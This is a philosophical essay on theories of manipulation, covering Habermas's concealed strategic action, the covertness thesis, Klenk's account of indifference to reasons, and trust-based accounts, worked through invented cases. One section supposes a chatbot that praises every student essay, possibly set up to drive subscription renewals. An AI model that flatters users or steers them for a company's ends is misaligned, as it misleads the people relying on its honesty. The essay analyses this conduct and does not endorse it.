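Criminal lawyers often grade mental states by seriousness, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. To apply the scale to manipulation, it helps to keep the act the same and change only the person's mental state. Suppose a door-to-door burglar alarm salesman tells a widow who lives alone that there have been a lot of break-ins nearby lately. She gets frightened and buys his most expensive system. He wants the sale in every version of the case.

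In the first version, he makes the remark on purpose to frighten her more than the facts warrant, because frightened people don't compare prices.

In the second case, frightening her is not his purpose. He would be just as happy if she bought the alarm to get cheaper insurance. But he knows from hundreds of doorstep visits that the remark frightens people who live alone, and he makes it anyway.

In the third, he heard about the break-ins from a colleague and hasn't checked. It crosses his mind that the story may not be true and that the widow looks nervous, but he has eleven more houses to visit. This is recklessness. In a comparable case from Dunstan, a busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is suitable for vegans without knowing whether it is, and the soup contains butter. Dunstan counts this as manipulation.

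In the last version, he is negligent. It is his first week, he is reciting the firm's script, and it hasn't occurred to him that the line might scare anyone, though he would have realised if he had looked at her face.

The accounts disagree about how many of these men are manipulators. Only the first clearly is on Noggle's 1996 account, since the second man foresees the excessive fear but isn't trying to produce it. Baron's formula covers the first three. Dunstan's revised definition takes in all four, because it counts anyone who sets out to influence another person without also meaning to avoid leading her astray. (Klenk calls manipulation "negligent" influence, but he gives the word a special sense that covers the first man as well as the last.)

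Baron's line seems roughly right. The beginner should have paid more attention, but it seems more natural to say that the firm manipulated the widow through him. Still, in all four versions she heard the same words and bought the same alarm out of the same fear. The differences between the men clearly affect how much we should blame them, but it is less clear that those differences affect whether she has been wronged.

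Joan's counterpart would be a fifth salesman, who thinks he is only making conversation. He always mentions break-ins to people on their own and never to couples, and he would be astonished if a colleague pointed this out. He seems to have the first man's purpose but the beginner's lack of awareness, so the scale, which assumes that people know what they are trying to do, has no obvious place for him.

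## Manipulation as concealed strategic action: Habermas's account

The fifth salesman, who frightens lonely customers into buying alarms while honestly believing that he is making conversation, does have a place in the theory of Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas classifies social actions by people's aims and whether they are open about them. Manipulation is one of the resulting kinds of action, and the salesman's behaviour is closely related to it.

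### Three claims in one request

For Habermas, people act communicatively when they try to reach an understanding with each other and act on what they agree on. They act strategically when they try to get a result by influencing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* says that he regards strategic action as the social version of instrumental action, in which a person picks the best means to an end.

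Suppose Ruth tells her brother Daniel that she has to work on Friday and asks him to drive their mother to her appointment at the eye clinic that day. Habermas thinks that anyone who says something like this makes three claims at once. Ruth claims that what she says is true, so there is an appointment on Friday and she is working. She claims that her request is right, meaning that she is entitled to make it, perhaps because it is Daniel's turn. And she claims to be sincere. Daniel can challenge any of the three, and Ruth has implicitly guaranteed that she could answer him.

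As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains, a speaker backs a claim to truth with grounds and a claim to rightness with a justification, but has to prove sincerity by showing that she can be trusted. If Daniel doubts the date, Ruth can show him the letter from the clinic. If he doubts that she means what she says, he can doubt a second assurance for the same reason, so he has to judge by how she behaves.

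Habermas seems to have assumed more than argued that there are exactly three claims. Andreas Dorschel points out that people also reject remarks for their volume or style. Daniel, for example, might object that Ruth is shouting. But the number of claims hardly affects Habermas's account of manipulation, which depends on sincerity.

### The same request, made four ways

If Ruth acts communicatively, she asks Daniel because she is working on Friday and thinks it is his turn. If he replies that he went the last two times, she has to answer him or find someone else.

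Strategic action can be open or concealed. Ruth acts strategically in the open if she stops arguing about whose turn it is and offers to have Daniel's children for a week in August if he drives, or threatens never to have them again if he doesn't. Daniel may resent the threat, but he knows what she is doing. A lecture from the software company ATLAS.ti gives bullying and offering rewards as examples of open strategic action.

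Concealed strategic action rests on deception, either conscious or unconscious. Habermas calls the conscious kind manipulation. Suppose Ruth really is working and it really is Daniel's turn, but she could easily swap her shift. She is asking because she wants him to sell her his share of the family house, and their mother has agreed to bring it up in the car, where he can't walk away. Everything Ruth tells him is true, and the request would be fair if she were making it for the reason she gives. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, quotes Habermas's definition, on which a manipulator deceives others about "the non-fulfillment of the conditions of communicative action" that he has apparently accepted.

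To illustrate the unconscious kind, suppose Ruth has no plan. She believes that she asks Daniel whenever she is busy. But for two years she has been busy only on Fridays when his new partner, whom she dislikes, comes to stay, and she would be hurt if anyone pointed this out. Ruth is deceiving herself about acting strategically, which Habermas calls systematically distorted communication. The fifth salesman is doing the same, and so is Joan if she gives her presents to make her relatives feel guilty.

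Habermas took this last idea from psychoanalysis. He first applied it to neurotic patients, whose words sound normal but have a meaning hidden even from the patients, and then to families. When one family member is upset and another stays calm, the first may take the calm for indifference and get angry, and then the other gets angry too. Habermas also extended the idea to whole societies, whose members may deceive themselves about their situation through shared convictions. Gross refines the idea through particular cases. One is the American doctor whose prescribing is biased by drug companies' promotions. Another comes from Victor Klemperer, a rabbi's son who fled Dresden near the end of the Second World War and befriended a Lithuanian pharmacist on the way. She opposed the war and disliked the Nazis, but after an air raid she told him that it was "a Jewish war after all".

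Gross counts the pharmacist's remark as systematically distorted because she was deceiving herself. But Habermas's definition also requires the self-deceived person to be acting strategically, and the pharmacist doesn't seem to have wanted anything from Klemperer. The doctor, too, may want nothing from his patients except that they get better. Gross says that such people have let a government or a special interest control what they say. If so, the drug company is the one acting strategically, and the doctor passes on its message in good faith, much as the beginner passed on his firm's line about break-ins.

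### Where the wrong lies

In the manipulative version, Ruth's fault is that she gives Daniel a reason as if it were the one she was acting on, and needs him to believe that it is. Wanting him to drive can't be the fault, because she wants that in all four versions. She also doesn't owe him an account of everything she thinks about the house.

Habermas calls this use of language parasitic. Like a lie, Ruth's request works only if Daniel thinks it is honest. People agree to most requests without checking, because those who make them usually mean what they say. Ruth relies on that trust without being sincere herself. If Daniel asked her why she wanted him to go, she would have to lie or give up her plan.

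This is more exact than saying that she acts in bad faith, and it explains why she seems to wrong Daniel even though she tells him nothing false. It is also a manipulator-centred explanation, or mostly one, because the wrong depends on a mismatch between Ruth's attitude towards Daniel and the one she presents.

Still, something can be parasitic without being wrong. A parody depends on the song it mocks and usually wrongs nobody. A harder case for this account is a friend who invites Daniel to a quiet dinner to get him to his surprise party. The friend does just what Ruth does, yet hardly anyone would think Daniel had a complaint. The obvious difference is that Daniel would be glad of the party but would object to the ambush in the car. If that explanation is right, withheld sincerity is only part of the wrong, and the rest depends on what the target would object to.

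The explanation also doesn't apply to the unconscious version. Daniel's trust is just as misplaced there, but Ruth isn't withholding anything she could have told him, so any complaint he has about her would have to be a different one.

### Habermas's revisions and his critics

Habermas at first drew the line between the two kinds of action too sharply. He used a distinction from the philosophy of language between a speaker's illocutionary aim, which is what she means to do in speaking (to request, warn or promise), and her perlocutionary aims, which are the further effects she hopes for, such as gratitude. In 1981 he wrote that people acting communicatively pursue illocutionary aims "and only illocutionary aims". On that definition hardly anyone acts communicatively, since even the honest Ruth, in asking Daniel, also wants to get her mother to the clinic. By 1986 he required only that speakers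 pursue their illocutionary aims "without reservation", and he allowed them to seek further results through the agreement they reached that way. The new wording suits manipulation better because both the honest and the manipulative Ruth have a further goal, but only the manipulative Ruth has a reservation.

In another revision, from 1999, Habermas answered the complaint that he had conflated understanding what someone says with agreeing with her about what ought to be done. He distinguished weak communicative action, in which speakers claim only that something is true, from strong communicative action, in which they also appeal to norms that both sides share. Ruth's communicative action is weak when she tells Daniel that the ring road will be closed on Friday and strong when she tells him that it is his turn. She could have a hidden purpose in saying either, so the revision leaves the classification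 largely unchanged.

A more serious objection concerns the contrast between seeking agreement and seeking success. Baurmann (1985) argues in *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding* that someone who wants agreement is pursuing an end like any other. She looks for the most relevant and forceful arguments and judges them by whether they are likely to work. The councillor does this when she talks to shopkeepers about passing trade and to parents about the school run. If she is acting strategically, so is almost everyone who argues well, and there seems to be no distinction left.

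Baurmann is right that wanting to succeed doesn't make someone strategic in any objectionable sense. But the councillor can tell the parents that she picked the school run because she thought it would matter to them, without weakening her argument, whereas a similar admission from the manipulative Ruth would undermine her request. This suggests that Habermas's account of manipulation needs only the distinction between open and concealed aims, not a special kind of action that isn't aimed at success.

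This account of manipulation can probably also do without Habermas's most ambitious thesis, that strategic action in general depends on communicative action. Most commentators think he failed to prove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. Uwe Steinhoff argues that communicative action depends on strategic action instead, while Joseph Heath thinks Habermas's conclusion is right and offers a better argument for it. Whoever is right, deceptive speech still plausibly depends on honest speech, because nobody would believe a liar if nobody ever told the truth.

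Critics have also objected that Habermas tends to treat strategic action as selfish, which it needn't be. When Irving lies to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner, he acts strategically, but for her sake.

### Hidden intentions and hidden influence

Several more recent accounts also make manipulation depend on something hidden, though they disagree about what it is.

Radim Belohrad's view (2019), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is the closest to Habermas's. Belohrad holds that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield's definition (2020) requires less concealment. The manipulator's methods must obscure his intentions and make them deniable, but the target may still strongly suspect them. Whitfield also requires that the manipulator be trying to move the target away from what he takes the target's own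 will to be. Ruth fits both definitions if she thinks that Daniel would rather not discuss the house. Her intention is deniable because, if he guesses what the drive is for and accuses her, she can say that she has a shift.

In their work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) focus on the influence instead of the intention. They hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", a view philosophers call the covertness thesis. The target must be unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily. They add that, strictly speaking, someone whose influence is noticed has only tried to manipulate the target.

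The covertness thesis applies to some cases that Habermas's theory doesn't naturally cover, because his is mainly a theory of speech. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level so that people will eat more of it hasn't said anything to them, so it is hard to find a claim to sincerity that he has failed to honour. But his influence may still be hidden, and on the covertness thesis that would be a reason to ask whether it is manipulative, though the answer is disputed.

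It also offers a simple way to tell manipulation from coercion, since coercion works only if the target knows about it. Klenk thinks this is the thesis's main theoretical attraction, but he rejects the thesis because some manipulation is open.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk takes one example from Anne Barnhill (2014). Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip. Barnhill says a guilt trip like this can be entirely obvious to its target.

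Another comes from Moti Gorin (2014). Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and vividly describing the pleasures of being drunk. He does not hide why he is doing this. After a stressful event she gives in, starts missing work, and loses the promotion to him.

None of the four accounts easily counts the rival as a manipulator. Habermas would put him under open strategic action. The rival projects exactly the intentions he has, so he doesn't fit Belohrad's account. He has left himself nothing to deny, so he doesn't fit Whitfield's. His colleague can see what he is doing, so he doesn't seem to fit the covertness thesis either.

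Mike, the father, probably means what he says, and his claim that a daughter shouldn't put her parents through this is a claim to rightness that Janice could dispute. The first time he says it, he may be acting communicatively. By the fifth time, when she has already heard the reason and he is repeating it because it hurts, he is pressuring her. But the pressure is open, so Habermas would still not call it manipulation.

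Defenders of these accounts could accept this result and say that the rival tempts and sabotages his colleague, which is bad enough without our also calling it manipulation. Habermas can say this more comfortably than the others, because he used the word to label one branch of a classification and wasn't trying to capture everything people ordinarily mean by it. But the result is a serious problem for a general definition, because guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are among the first examples of manipulation that people give, and they are usually impossible to miss. Klenk also cites Allen Wood, who finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Wood may be wrong to be appalled, but he doesn't seem to be misusing the word.

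Whitfield's requirement of deniability helps with Mike, who could say he was only telling Janice how her parents feel, but not with the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether it helps with nagging and peer pressure, since these seem to work just as well when nobody could plausibly deny their purpose.

A better defence of the covertness thesis is that part of an influence can be hidden even when its aim isn't. The alcoholic knows what her rival wants, but she may not notice how his stories are wearing down her resolve. Klenk anticipates this defence with the example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn thirty and had no plans for children. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows precisely why and tries to ignore them, but begins to have doubts anyway. She may still be unable to feel the effect as it happens.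 But that is true of most influences, including good arguments and friends' enthusiasm, so a defender who relies on this will have trouble explaining why those aren't manipulative too.

Defenders could also weaken the thesis and claim that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence. This would account for manipulators whose targets find them out, a case Klenk addresses in a separate argument, but not for manipulators who never tried to hide anything.

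So concealment probably isn't necessary for manipulation, although it explains a good deal about the cases where it occurs. Ruth's brother can complain that she used his trust in what she said, but the alcoholic can't, because her rival never asked her to trust him. If a single fault in the manipulator explains both cases, it must be one that a perfectly frank person can have. Klenk proposes that the fault is not caring whether the target sees reasons.

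### Whether a language model can claim to be sincere

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that it enjoyed her essay. If a teacher said this, it would carry a claim to sincerity, which for Habermas is a claim that the words fit the speaker's inner world. The student will probably hear the same claim from the chatbot. A language model can often give grounds for what it asserts, and it can justify its advice. But if it has no inner world, its words can neither fit nor misrepresent one.

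One could reply that Daniel also has no access to Ruth's inner world and has to judge her by her conduct. The student can test the model in the same way, by submitting a dreadful essay and seeing whether the model says it enjoyed that one too. But when Ruth's conduct matches her words, the match is evidence of what she feels or intends. In a model without feelings or intentions, it would show only that the model's statements are reliable, which is worth knowing but doesn't make them sincere. Someone who thinks that a model's internal states can amount to intentions will reject this argument, and may be right to.

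Even if a model can't be sincere, its praise isn't necessarily manipulative. Conscious deception requires the model to know something and conceal it. Systematically distorted communication requires self-deception, and a model that calls itself frank while praising every essay may just be producing a false description of itself. "Strategic" fits better where a company has set up the model to produce a result, such as getting the student to renew her subscription, but the strategy may then be entirely the company's. In Habermas's terms, the speech of a model without attitudes seems best described as neither strategic nor distorted. Such a model would resemble the doctor who repeats what the drug company told him, though the doctor believes what he says.

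## Indifference to whether the target sees reasons

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the man who tempts his colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink is at fault for how he chose his method. The fault must be something other than concealment, because the man tempts his colleague openly.

### Klenk's definition

In 2021 Klenk defined manipulation as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, while disregarding whether that method reveals to her any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it. The first condition, the aim, excludes accidental influence, such as when a handsome man's looks make passers-by envious. The second, the disregard, separates manipulation from persuasion, because a persuader picks an argument to show the other person why she should agree.

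Klenk explains the disregard with a counterfactual. A typical manipulator thinks, perhaps not consciously, that he wants the target to do something and would have used the same method even if it hadn't shown her any reason to do it. The alcoholic's rival would have told his stories about the pleasures of drink whether or not they gave her a reason to drink, as long as they tempted her. By contrast, someone who recommends a dentist by telling a nervous friend that the dentist is gentle wouldn't have mentioned the gentleness if it weren't a reason to go.

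Klenk also applies the test to the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends its users, asking whether the designers would have chosen these reminders if the reminders had revealed no reasons for being mindful. Klenk writes that the reminders are manipulative if the answer is no, but this must be a slip. Designers who only want people to keep opening the app would have chosen the reminders anyway, so a yes counts against them.

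Disregarding whether a method reveals reasons is different from disregarding the target's interests. A father who gets his four-year-old into her coat by racing her to the door cares that she is warm, but he isn't trying to show her why she needs a coat, so on Klenk's definition he manipulates her. Conversely, Klenk thinks a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine can care nothing about the people who read it and still not manipulate them. He uses this case to answer the suggestion that manipulators are people who don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. That standard would oblige us to look after the interests of everyone we influence, which is too much to ask. But the marketer avoids manipulating people only if he chose the poster because it tells them about the benefits. If he chose it because it sells, and would have used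 a picture of a sunset if that sold more, he too is manipulating them on Klenk's definition.

The influencer's reason for choosing a particular means can also differ from his reason for influencing people at all. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, imagines an organisation that explains its algorithm to the public out of moral conviction and has to choose between text and video. Choosing video because people learn better from it isn't manipulation, but choosing it to win favour with users is. Viewers might see the same video and learn the same things in both cases. Klenk accepts this, because he thinks manipulation depends only on whether the influencer chose the method in order to reveal reasons, not on whether it succeeds in revealing them.

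### Carelessness, negligence, indifference

Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. He called it negligence in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and again in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022), where Iago is clever and highly deliberate yet "utterly negligent regarding Othello's reasons". By 2023 he preferred indifference. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), he explains that "carelessness" made people think of manipulators as lazy, when many plan with great care. "Negligence" has a similar drawback, since the alarm salesman who sets out to frighten a widow does something worse than fail to take care.

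The new definition matters more than the new name. In the negligence version, an influencer had to satisfy two counterfactuals to avoid manipulating someone: if his method hadn't revealed reasons, he would have chosen a different one, and whatever method he chose would have revealed reasons. Klenk added the second because of Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*. If the only way to influence Spock is to send him written proofs, every available method reveals reasons, so it seems that nobody could manipulate him. Klenk disagrees, since people can use good arguments for bad purposes.

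But the addition doesn't solve the problem, because any proof one might send Spock would still reveal reasons. It would also wrongly count a teacher as a manipulator if she tried her best to explain something but picked a hopeless example, because her method would reveal no reasons.

The 2023 version avoids both results. It defines manipulation as influence that aims at an effect, where the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the influencer chose his means. Someone who sends Spock a proof just because proofs work on him is therefore manipulating him. The teacher isn't manipulating anyone, because she chose her example in order to explain.

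### The parallel with bullshit

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar tries to make people believe what he thinks is false, so he has to pay attention to what is true, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. According to Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter hides this indifference. Cova gives the example of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who ended a 1973 television interview with two baffling sentences and reportedly explained later that he had said them for the assonance. Klenk's manipulator treats reasons as Lacan treated truth, trying neither to stop the target from seeing them nor to help her see them.

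Klenk's manipulator doesn't have to hide his attitude, however, which is why the alcoholic's rival can be one.

Iago fits the comparison badly, because he is more like the liar. Othello has good reasons to trust Desdemona, and Iago's plot would fail if Othello saw them clearly, so Iago is not indifferent and works hard to hide them. If manipulation required the sort of indifference that Frankfurt contrasts with lying, Iago, the standard example of a manipulator, wouldn't count as one. The 2023 definition does cover him, because it requires only that the manipulator lack the aim of revealing reasons to the target, and someone who wants to hide those reasons lacks that aim. Iago is therefore not a counterexample to the definition, but "indifference" is a misleading name for what it requires.

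Klenk might reply that Iago cares about hiding the truth only as a means to an end. He says something similar about fraudsters, who want the money and would be just as happy to get it without deceiving anyone. Only a rare "Augustinian" fraudster deceives people for its own sake. Cova also mentions Augustinian liars, but as part of an objection that if caring about truth only as a means counts as indifference to it, then nearly every liar is a bullshitter, and Frankfurt wanted to keep the two apart. Klenk can more easily accept the equivalent result about fraudsters, because most people already think of them as manipulators.

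Cova's main criticism of Frankfurt is that some bullshitters care a good deal about truth. He borrows a comedian's example of a French menu that describes fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Whoever wrote that checked what was in the dish and wouldn't have used the same words for venison. People who inflate their CVs are similarly careful not to write anything false. Cova concludes that a claim is bullshit because it looks interesting at first and turns out not to be, not because of the attitude of the person making it.

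The menu is not a counterexample to Klenk's account of manipulation, since its author chose the words to make fish and potatoes sound expensive, not to help anyone decide whether to order them. But if Cova is right, Klenk can't cite bullshit as a settled example of something that depends on the speaker's attitude.

### The politician with good arguments

On Klenk's account, Moti Gorin's environmental politician is a manipulator because she chose her arguments to win votes. The arguments do reveal reasons, but she would have used slogans about football instead if those had polled better.

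The case is less clear than it looks, because the politician's arguments show voters that they should protect the environment but not that they should vote for her. If she plans to forget about the environment once elected, she has misled them about what they will get for their votes, and their complaint is an ordinary one about deception. But suppose she keeps every promise because she wants to win again. Then the voters had good reasons to vote for her, saw those reasons, and got the policies they wanted. She is still a manipulator on Klenk's account, but it is much harder to feel that she has done anything to them.

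Another of Cova's examples increases this doubt. A scientist wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth. He knows he'll win only if his theories are true, so he checks his evidence scrupulously and corrects his mistakes. Cova thinks it would be very strange to say he is bullshitting when he presents his work. It would be about as strange to say he is manipulating his colleagues. Yet he treats them much as the politician treats her voters, offering them good reasons because that will get him what he wants.

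In a footnote about mixed motives, Klenk tentatively suggests a way to separate the two cases. A manager who explains something to an employee isn't a manipulator just because she also wants to finish work for the day. The wish to reveal reasons needn't be her only or main motive, as long as it helps to cause her choice. We can check this by asking whether she would make the same choice in a range of other circumstances. The politician wouldn't, since next month's poll could change everything she says. The scientist might, if he would still present his evidence honestly when fudging it a little would impress the committee more.

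This seems to explain fairly well why the politician makes people uneasy, since they can't rely on her to keep giving them good arguments. But Cova's scientist, who wants the prize above all, might well fudge his results if he could win that way. We would then have to say that he is manipulating his colleagues today, with sound theories and honest data, because of what he would do in a situation that hasn't come up. It is also unclear how wide the range of circumstances should be. A doctor who explains the risks to every patient might frighten one of them if nothing else would save his life, but that doesn't make her a manipulator when she explains the risks to the others.

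So the example of the politician supports Klenk's view only weakly. People who already believe that motives make an influence manipulative will count her as a manipulator, but others can say that she is merely cynical.

### Too many manipulators

Klenk's definition covers many people. Parents often use whatever gets a small child into the bath. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may believe that his customers have good reasons to eat it, yet not try to show them those reasons. Klenk also grants that very many sellers count as manipulators, since they aren't trying to reveal the buyer's reasons.

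He replies that this is harmless, because calling an influence manipulative doesn't yet criticise it. He suspects that parents are often right to manipulate young children. The reply is consistent, and it means he isn't accusing every parent and shopkeeper of wrongdoing.

Klenk's definition still isn't plausible as an account of what people mean by "manipulation". Suppose a woman sees a cricket ball flying towards a stranger's head and shouts "Duck!" She wants him to get his head down, and she would have shouted anything that did it faster. She isn't thinking about whether he will see a reason to duck, so by Klenk's test she manipulates him. Almost nobody would call this manipulation. Klenk can't simply dismiss that judgement, because he relies on the similar judgement that guilt trips and open temptation are manipulative to argue that manipulation needn't be hidden.

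Threats raise a different problem for Klenk, who wants one account to cover both trickery and pressure. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. This threat works by giving Carola a reason to eat, and Mark would have tried something else if it hadn't. By the counterfactual test, then, he does care whether his method reveals reasons. Klenk points out that coercers care a great deal about reasons, since a threat that gives the victim no reason to comply is useless. Yet in his other 2021 paper he allows that some coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added.

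Klenk could say that only reasons that exist independently of the influence count. Mark's lunch gives Carola no reason to eat it, so Mark would be a manipulator after all, and so would a mugger. But so would Ruth when she openly offers her brother a week's childcare for driving their mother, because her offer also creates a reason that wasn't there before. Klenk could instead say that manipulators and coercers never aim to reveal reasons for its own sake. That is true, but neither does Ruth when she makes her offer. The account seems able to cover pressure only if it also covers ordinary bargains.

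### What it takes to reveal a reason

Klenk says a method reveals reasons if it helps the target act on her reasons because she recognises them. The method doesn't have to be an argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. Klenk disagrees, because people often have good reasons for feelings and habits they haven't reflected on. A film of starving children can therefore reveal a reason to give money, even though it works by upsetting people.

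On this view, some nudges are innocent. If a cafeteria manager moves the salad because customers in a hurry don't notice it, and many of them would like some, he is helping them see an option they have reason to choose. He isn't doing that if he moves it because people take whatever is nearest. The salad ends up on the same shelf either way, so we have to know why he moved it to judge whether the nudge is innocent.

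Giving people information isn't always enough to reveal reasons to them, either. Klenk cites research by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), which found that telling people an advertisement had been personalised for them did little to change their decisions. He concludes that an influencer who wants to reveal reasons must learn how the target thinks. A skilled manipulator learns this too, so close study of the target isn't evidence of either a wish to reveal reasons or indifference to doing so.

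The most difficult case here is Mike, whose guilt trip keeps his daughter Janice from going to New York. Klenk says his definition correctly classifies Mike as a manipulator. But Mike thinks the guilt is deserved. He sees their fear as a reason for her to stay at home, and thinks the guilt will make her appreciate it. So he seems to be trying to reveal a reason to her. If he is, then on Klenk's account he isn't manipulating her, even if the reason is a poor one.

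Klenk can still object that Mike keeps repeating himself after Janice has understood, when he has nothing left to show her. That is a good answer for some fathers, but it doesn't apply to one who honestly believes his daughter hasn't yet grasped how much she is hurting them, and fathers like that can be the most relentless.

Werner (2024) argues that any account centred on the influencer can't ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. Klenk says that questions about the ideal of revealing reasons, including its justification, remain open. If Mike's own opinion determines what counts as a reason, he can excuse almost anything by being sincere. If the facts determine it, then whether he manipulates Janice depends on whether New York is dangerous and what she owes her parents, as well as on his attitude.

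Iago seems to pose the opposite problem, since he works hard to give Othello what look like reasons. Klenk answers that Iago didn't care whether Othello saw them, except as a way of getting him to act. This is true, but it is equally true of the Nobel-seeking scientist. A simpler answer is that the handkerchief is no reason to think Desdemona unfaithful, because Iago put it in Cassio's lodging himself. He knows that his method reveals no reason, and he uses it anyway. This answer works for Iago but not for the politician, whose arguments are good.

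### From indifference to wrongness

Klenk's definition is not a moral one, so it can't by itself explain why manipulation is wrong. The woman who shouts "Duck!" and the father racing his daughter to the door both meet the definition and do nothing wrong. Anyone who uses the definition to explain the wrong must also show that the target was owed something that indifference denies her, and why she was owed it.

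In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks a norm that requires persuasion in that context. Lovers may often manipulate each other without breaking any such norm. Parents may do so with toddlers, but less and less as the children become better able to respond to reasons. This fits what most people think about children. But if the norms are just local customs, then a husband who manages his wife instead of reasoning with her does nothing wrong in a society that expects it. If some deeper principle justifies the norms, that principle is the real explanation of why manipulation is wrong.

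Klenk also says that a manipulator treats people as objects or automatons that sometimes happen to "run on" reasons, and fails to respect their ability to respond to reasons. This lack of respect could be the deeper principle, and it fits the alarm salesman well, since he treats the widow's fear as a switch. But indifference alone doesn't make an act disrespectful. The stranger has no reason to feel disrespected because somebody shouted at him to duck. He would probably have reason to if she kept making decisions for him that he had time to think about, such as what to eat for lunch. So the disrespect seems to depend on whether the decision is the target's to make and whether there is time to give the target reasons.

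Loss of autonomy is a weaker candidate. As Klenk says, people who choose their methods only for their effectiveness will often, though not always, leave the target with a poorer understanding of her situation, and so less able to run her own life. Gorin's politician seems to be an exception.

In the 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago's influence is such an injustice insofar as norms require people to take care to reveal reasons to one another. To support this, Klenk imagines that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then have been true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

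The example suggests that the wrong isn't only that Othello ends up with a false belief. But Othello would be complaining about the scheming and ill will of a man who claimed to love him, which go well beyond indifference. Breaking a norm is also not enough to make an act unjust. People who talk through a concert break a norm, but we would normally call that rude rather than unjust. To show that indifference is unjust, Klenk would need to establish that people have a right to have others consider their reasons, and the words "insofar as" don't establish that.

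Another possibility is that indifference is wrong because it is dangerous. Someone who chooses his methods only for their effect will show people good reasons only when doing so works best, so he is likely to mislead them sooner or later. Klenk comes close to this idea when he says that in a world of omniscient, perfectly rational beings, who always see what they have reason to do, it wouldn't matter at all whether anyone tried to reveal reasons to them. He still thinks it is bad in our world that manipulators have the wrong motives, apart from any further harm. But if the same motives wouldn't matter among people whom nobody could mislead, then their wrongness seems to depend on a fact about the targets, namely how easily they can be misled.

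## Manipulation as betrayal of trust

Someone who chooses his methods only for their effect could ask why he should care whether other people see reasons. Greenspan expects complaints about rational autonomy to leave manipulators unmoved, but argues that they have a motive to behave better because they need people's trust to keep operating, and people can withdraw it. This motive is missing when the manipulator no longer needs that trust, as with a con man about to leave town. The dependence on trust also suggests another explanation of why manipulation is wrong, which is that the manipulator betrays a trust he relies on.

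### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. She trusts him if she also counts on him not wanting her to come to harm.

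The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* compares this with two later accounts. Richard Holton (1994) holds that we take a particular stance towards people we trust, treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail us. Katherine Hawley (2014) objects that we can treat someone as responsible without trusting them. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night, but if she has never committed to doing so, he has no reason to feel betrayed when there is no dinner.

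On Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to do it. The commitment can be unspoken. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague always brings too much lunch because she is a bad judge of quantities, and someone else eats the leftovers. He merely relies on her. But if they have got into the habit of planning the next day's lunch together, he can reasonably expect an apology when she turns up without any.

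Both accounts explain why an alarm clock, which has neither good will nor commitments, cannot betray anyone. If Baier is right, someone who betrays a trust has failed in his attitude to the person who trusted him. But Hawley thinks that a trustworthy person need only do what he is committed to doing, "regardless of motive". On her view, explaining manipulation as a breach of trust does not trace the wrong to the manipulator's attitude.

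"Betrayal" may also be too strong a word for most breaches of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a journal editor whose author misses an agreed deadline. The editor can feel let down, but hardly betrayed. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed, because their arrangement required some loyalty. Loyalty here means an exclusive or preferential commitment, which people expect from a spouse but not from someone they ask for the time.

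### Tom Sawyer and Ulysses

Greenspan's comparison of manipulation to price-fixing is almost literally true of Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer. Tom has to whitewash a fence and would rather be with his friends, so he pretends to love the job. Soon they are paying him for a turn. They know what whitewashing involves, but they judge its worth partly by his faked enthusiasm.

Greenspan sees no harm in this and suggests that the boys might laugh it off. That seems right, since boys who are always playing tricks on each other have little reason to complain about one more. It would be worse if Tom did the same to a trusting younger child who handed over his birthday money. Greenspan thinks manipulation is unfair to the extent that the manipulator takes more than his fair share of power over someone else's choice, and that how much is fair depends on the relationship.

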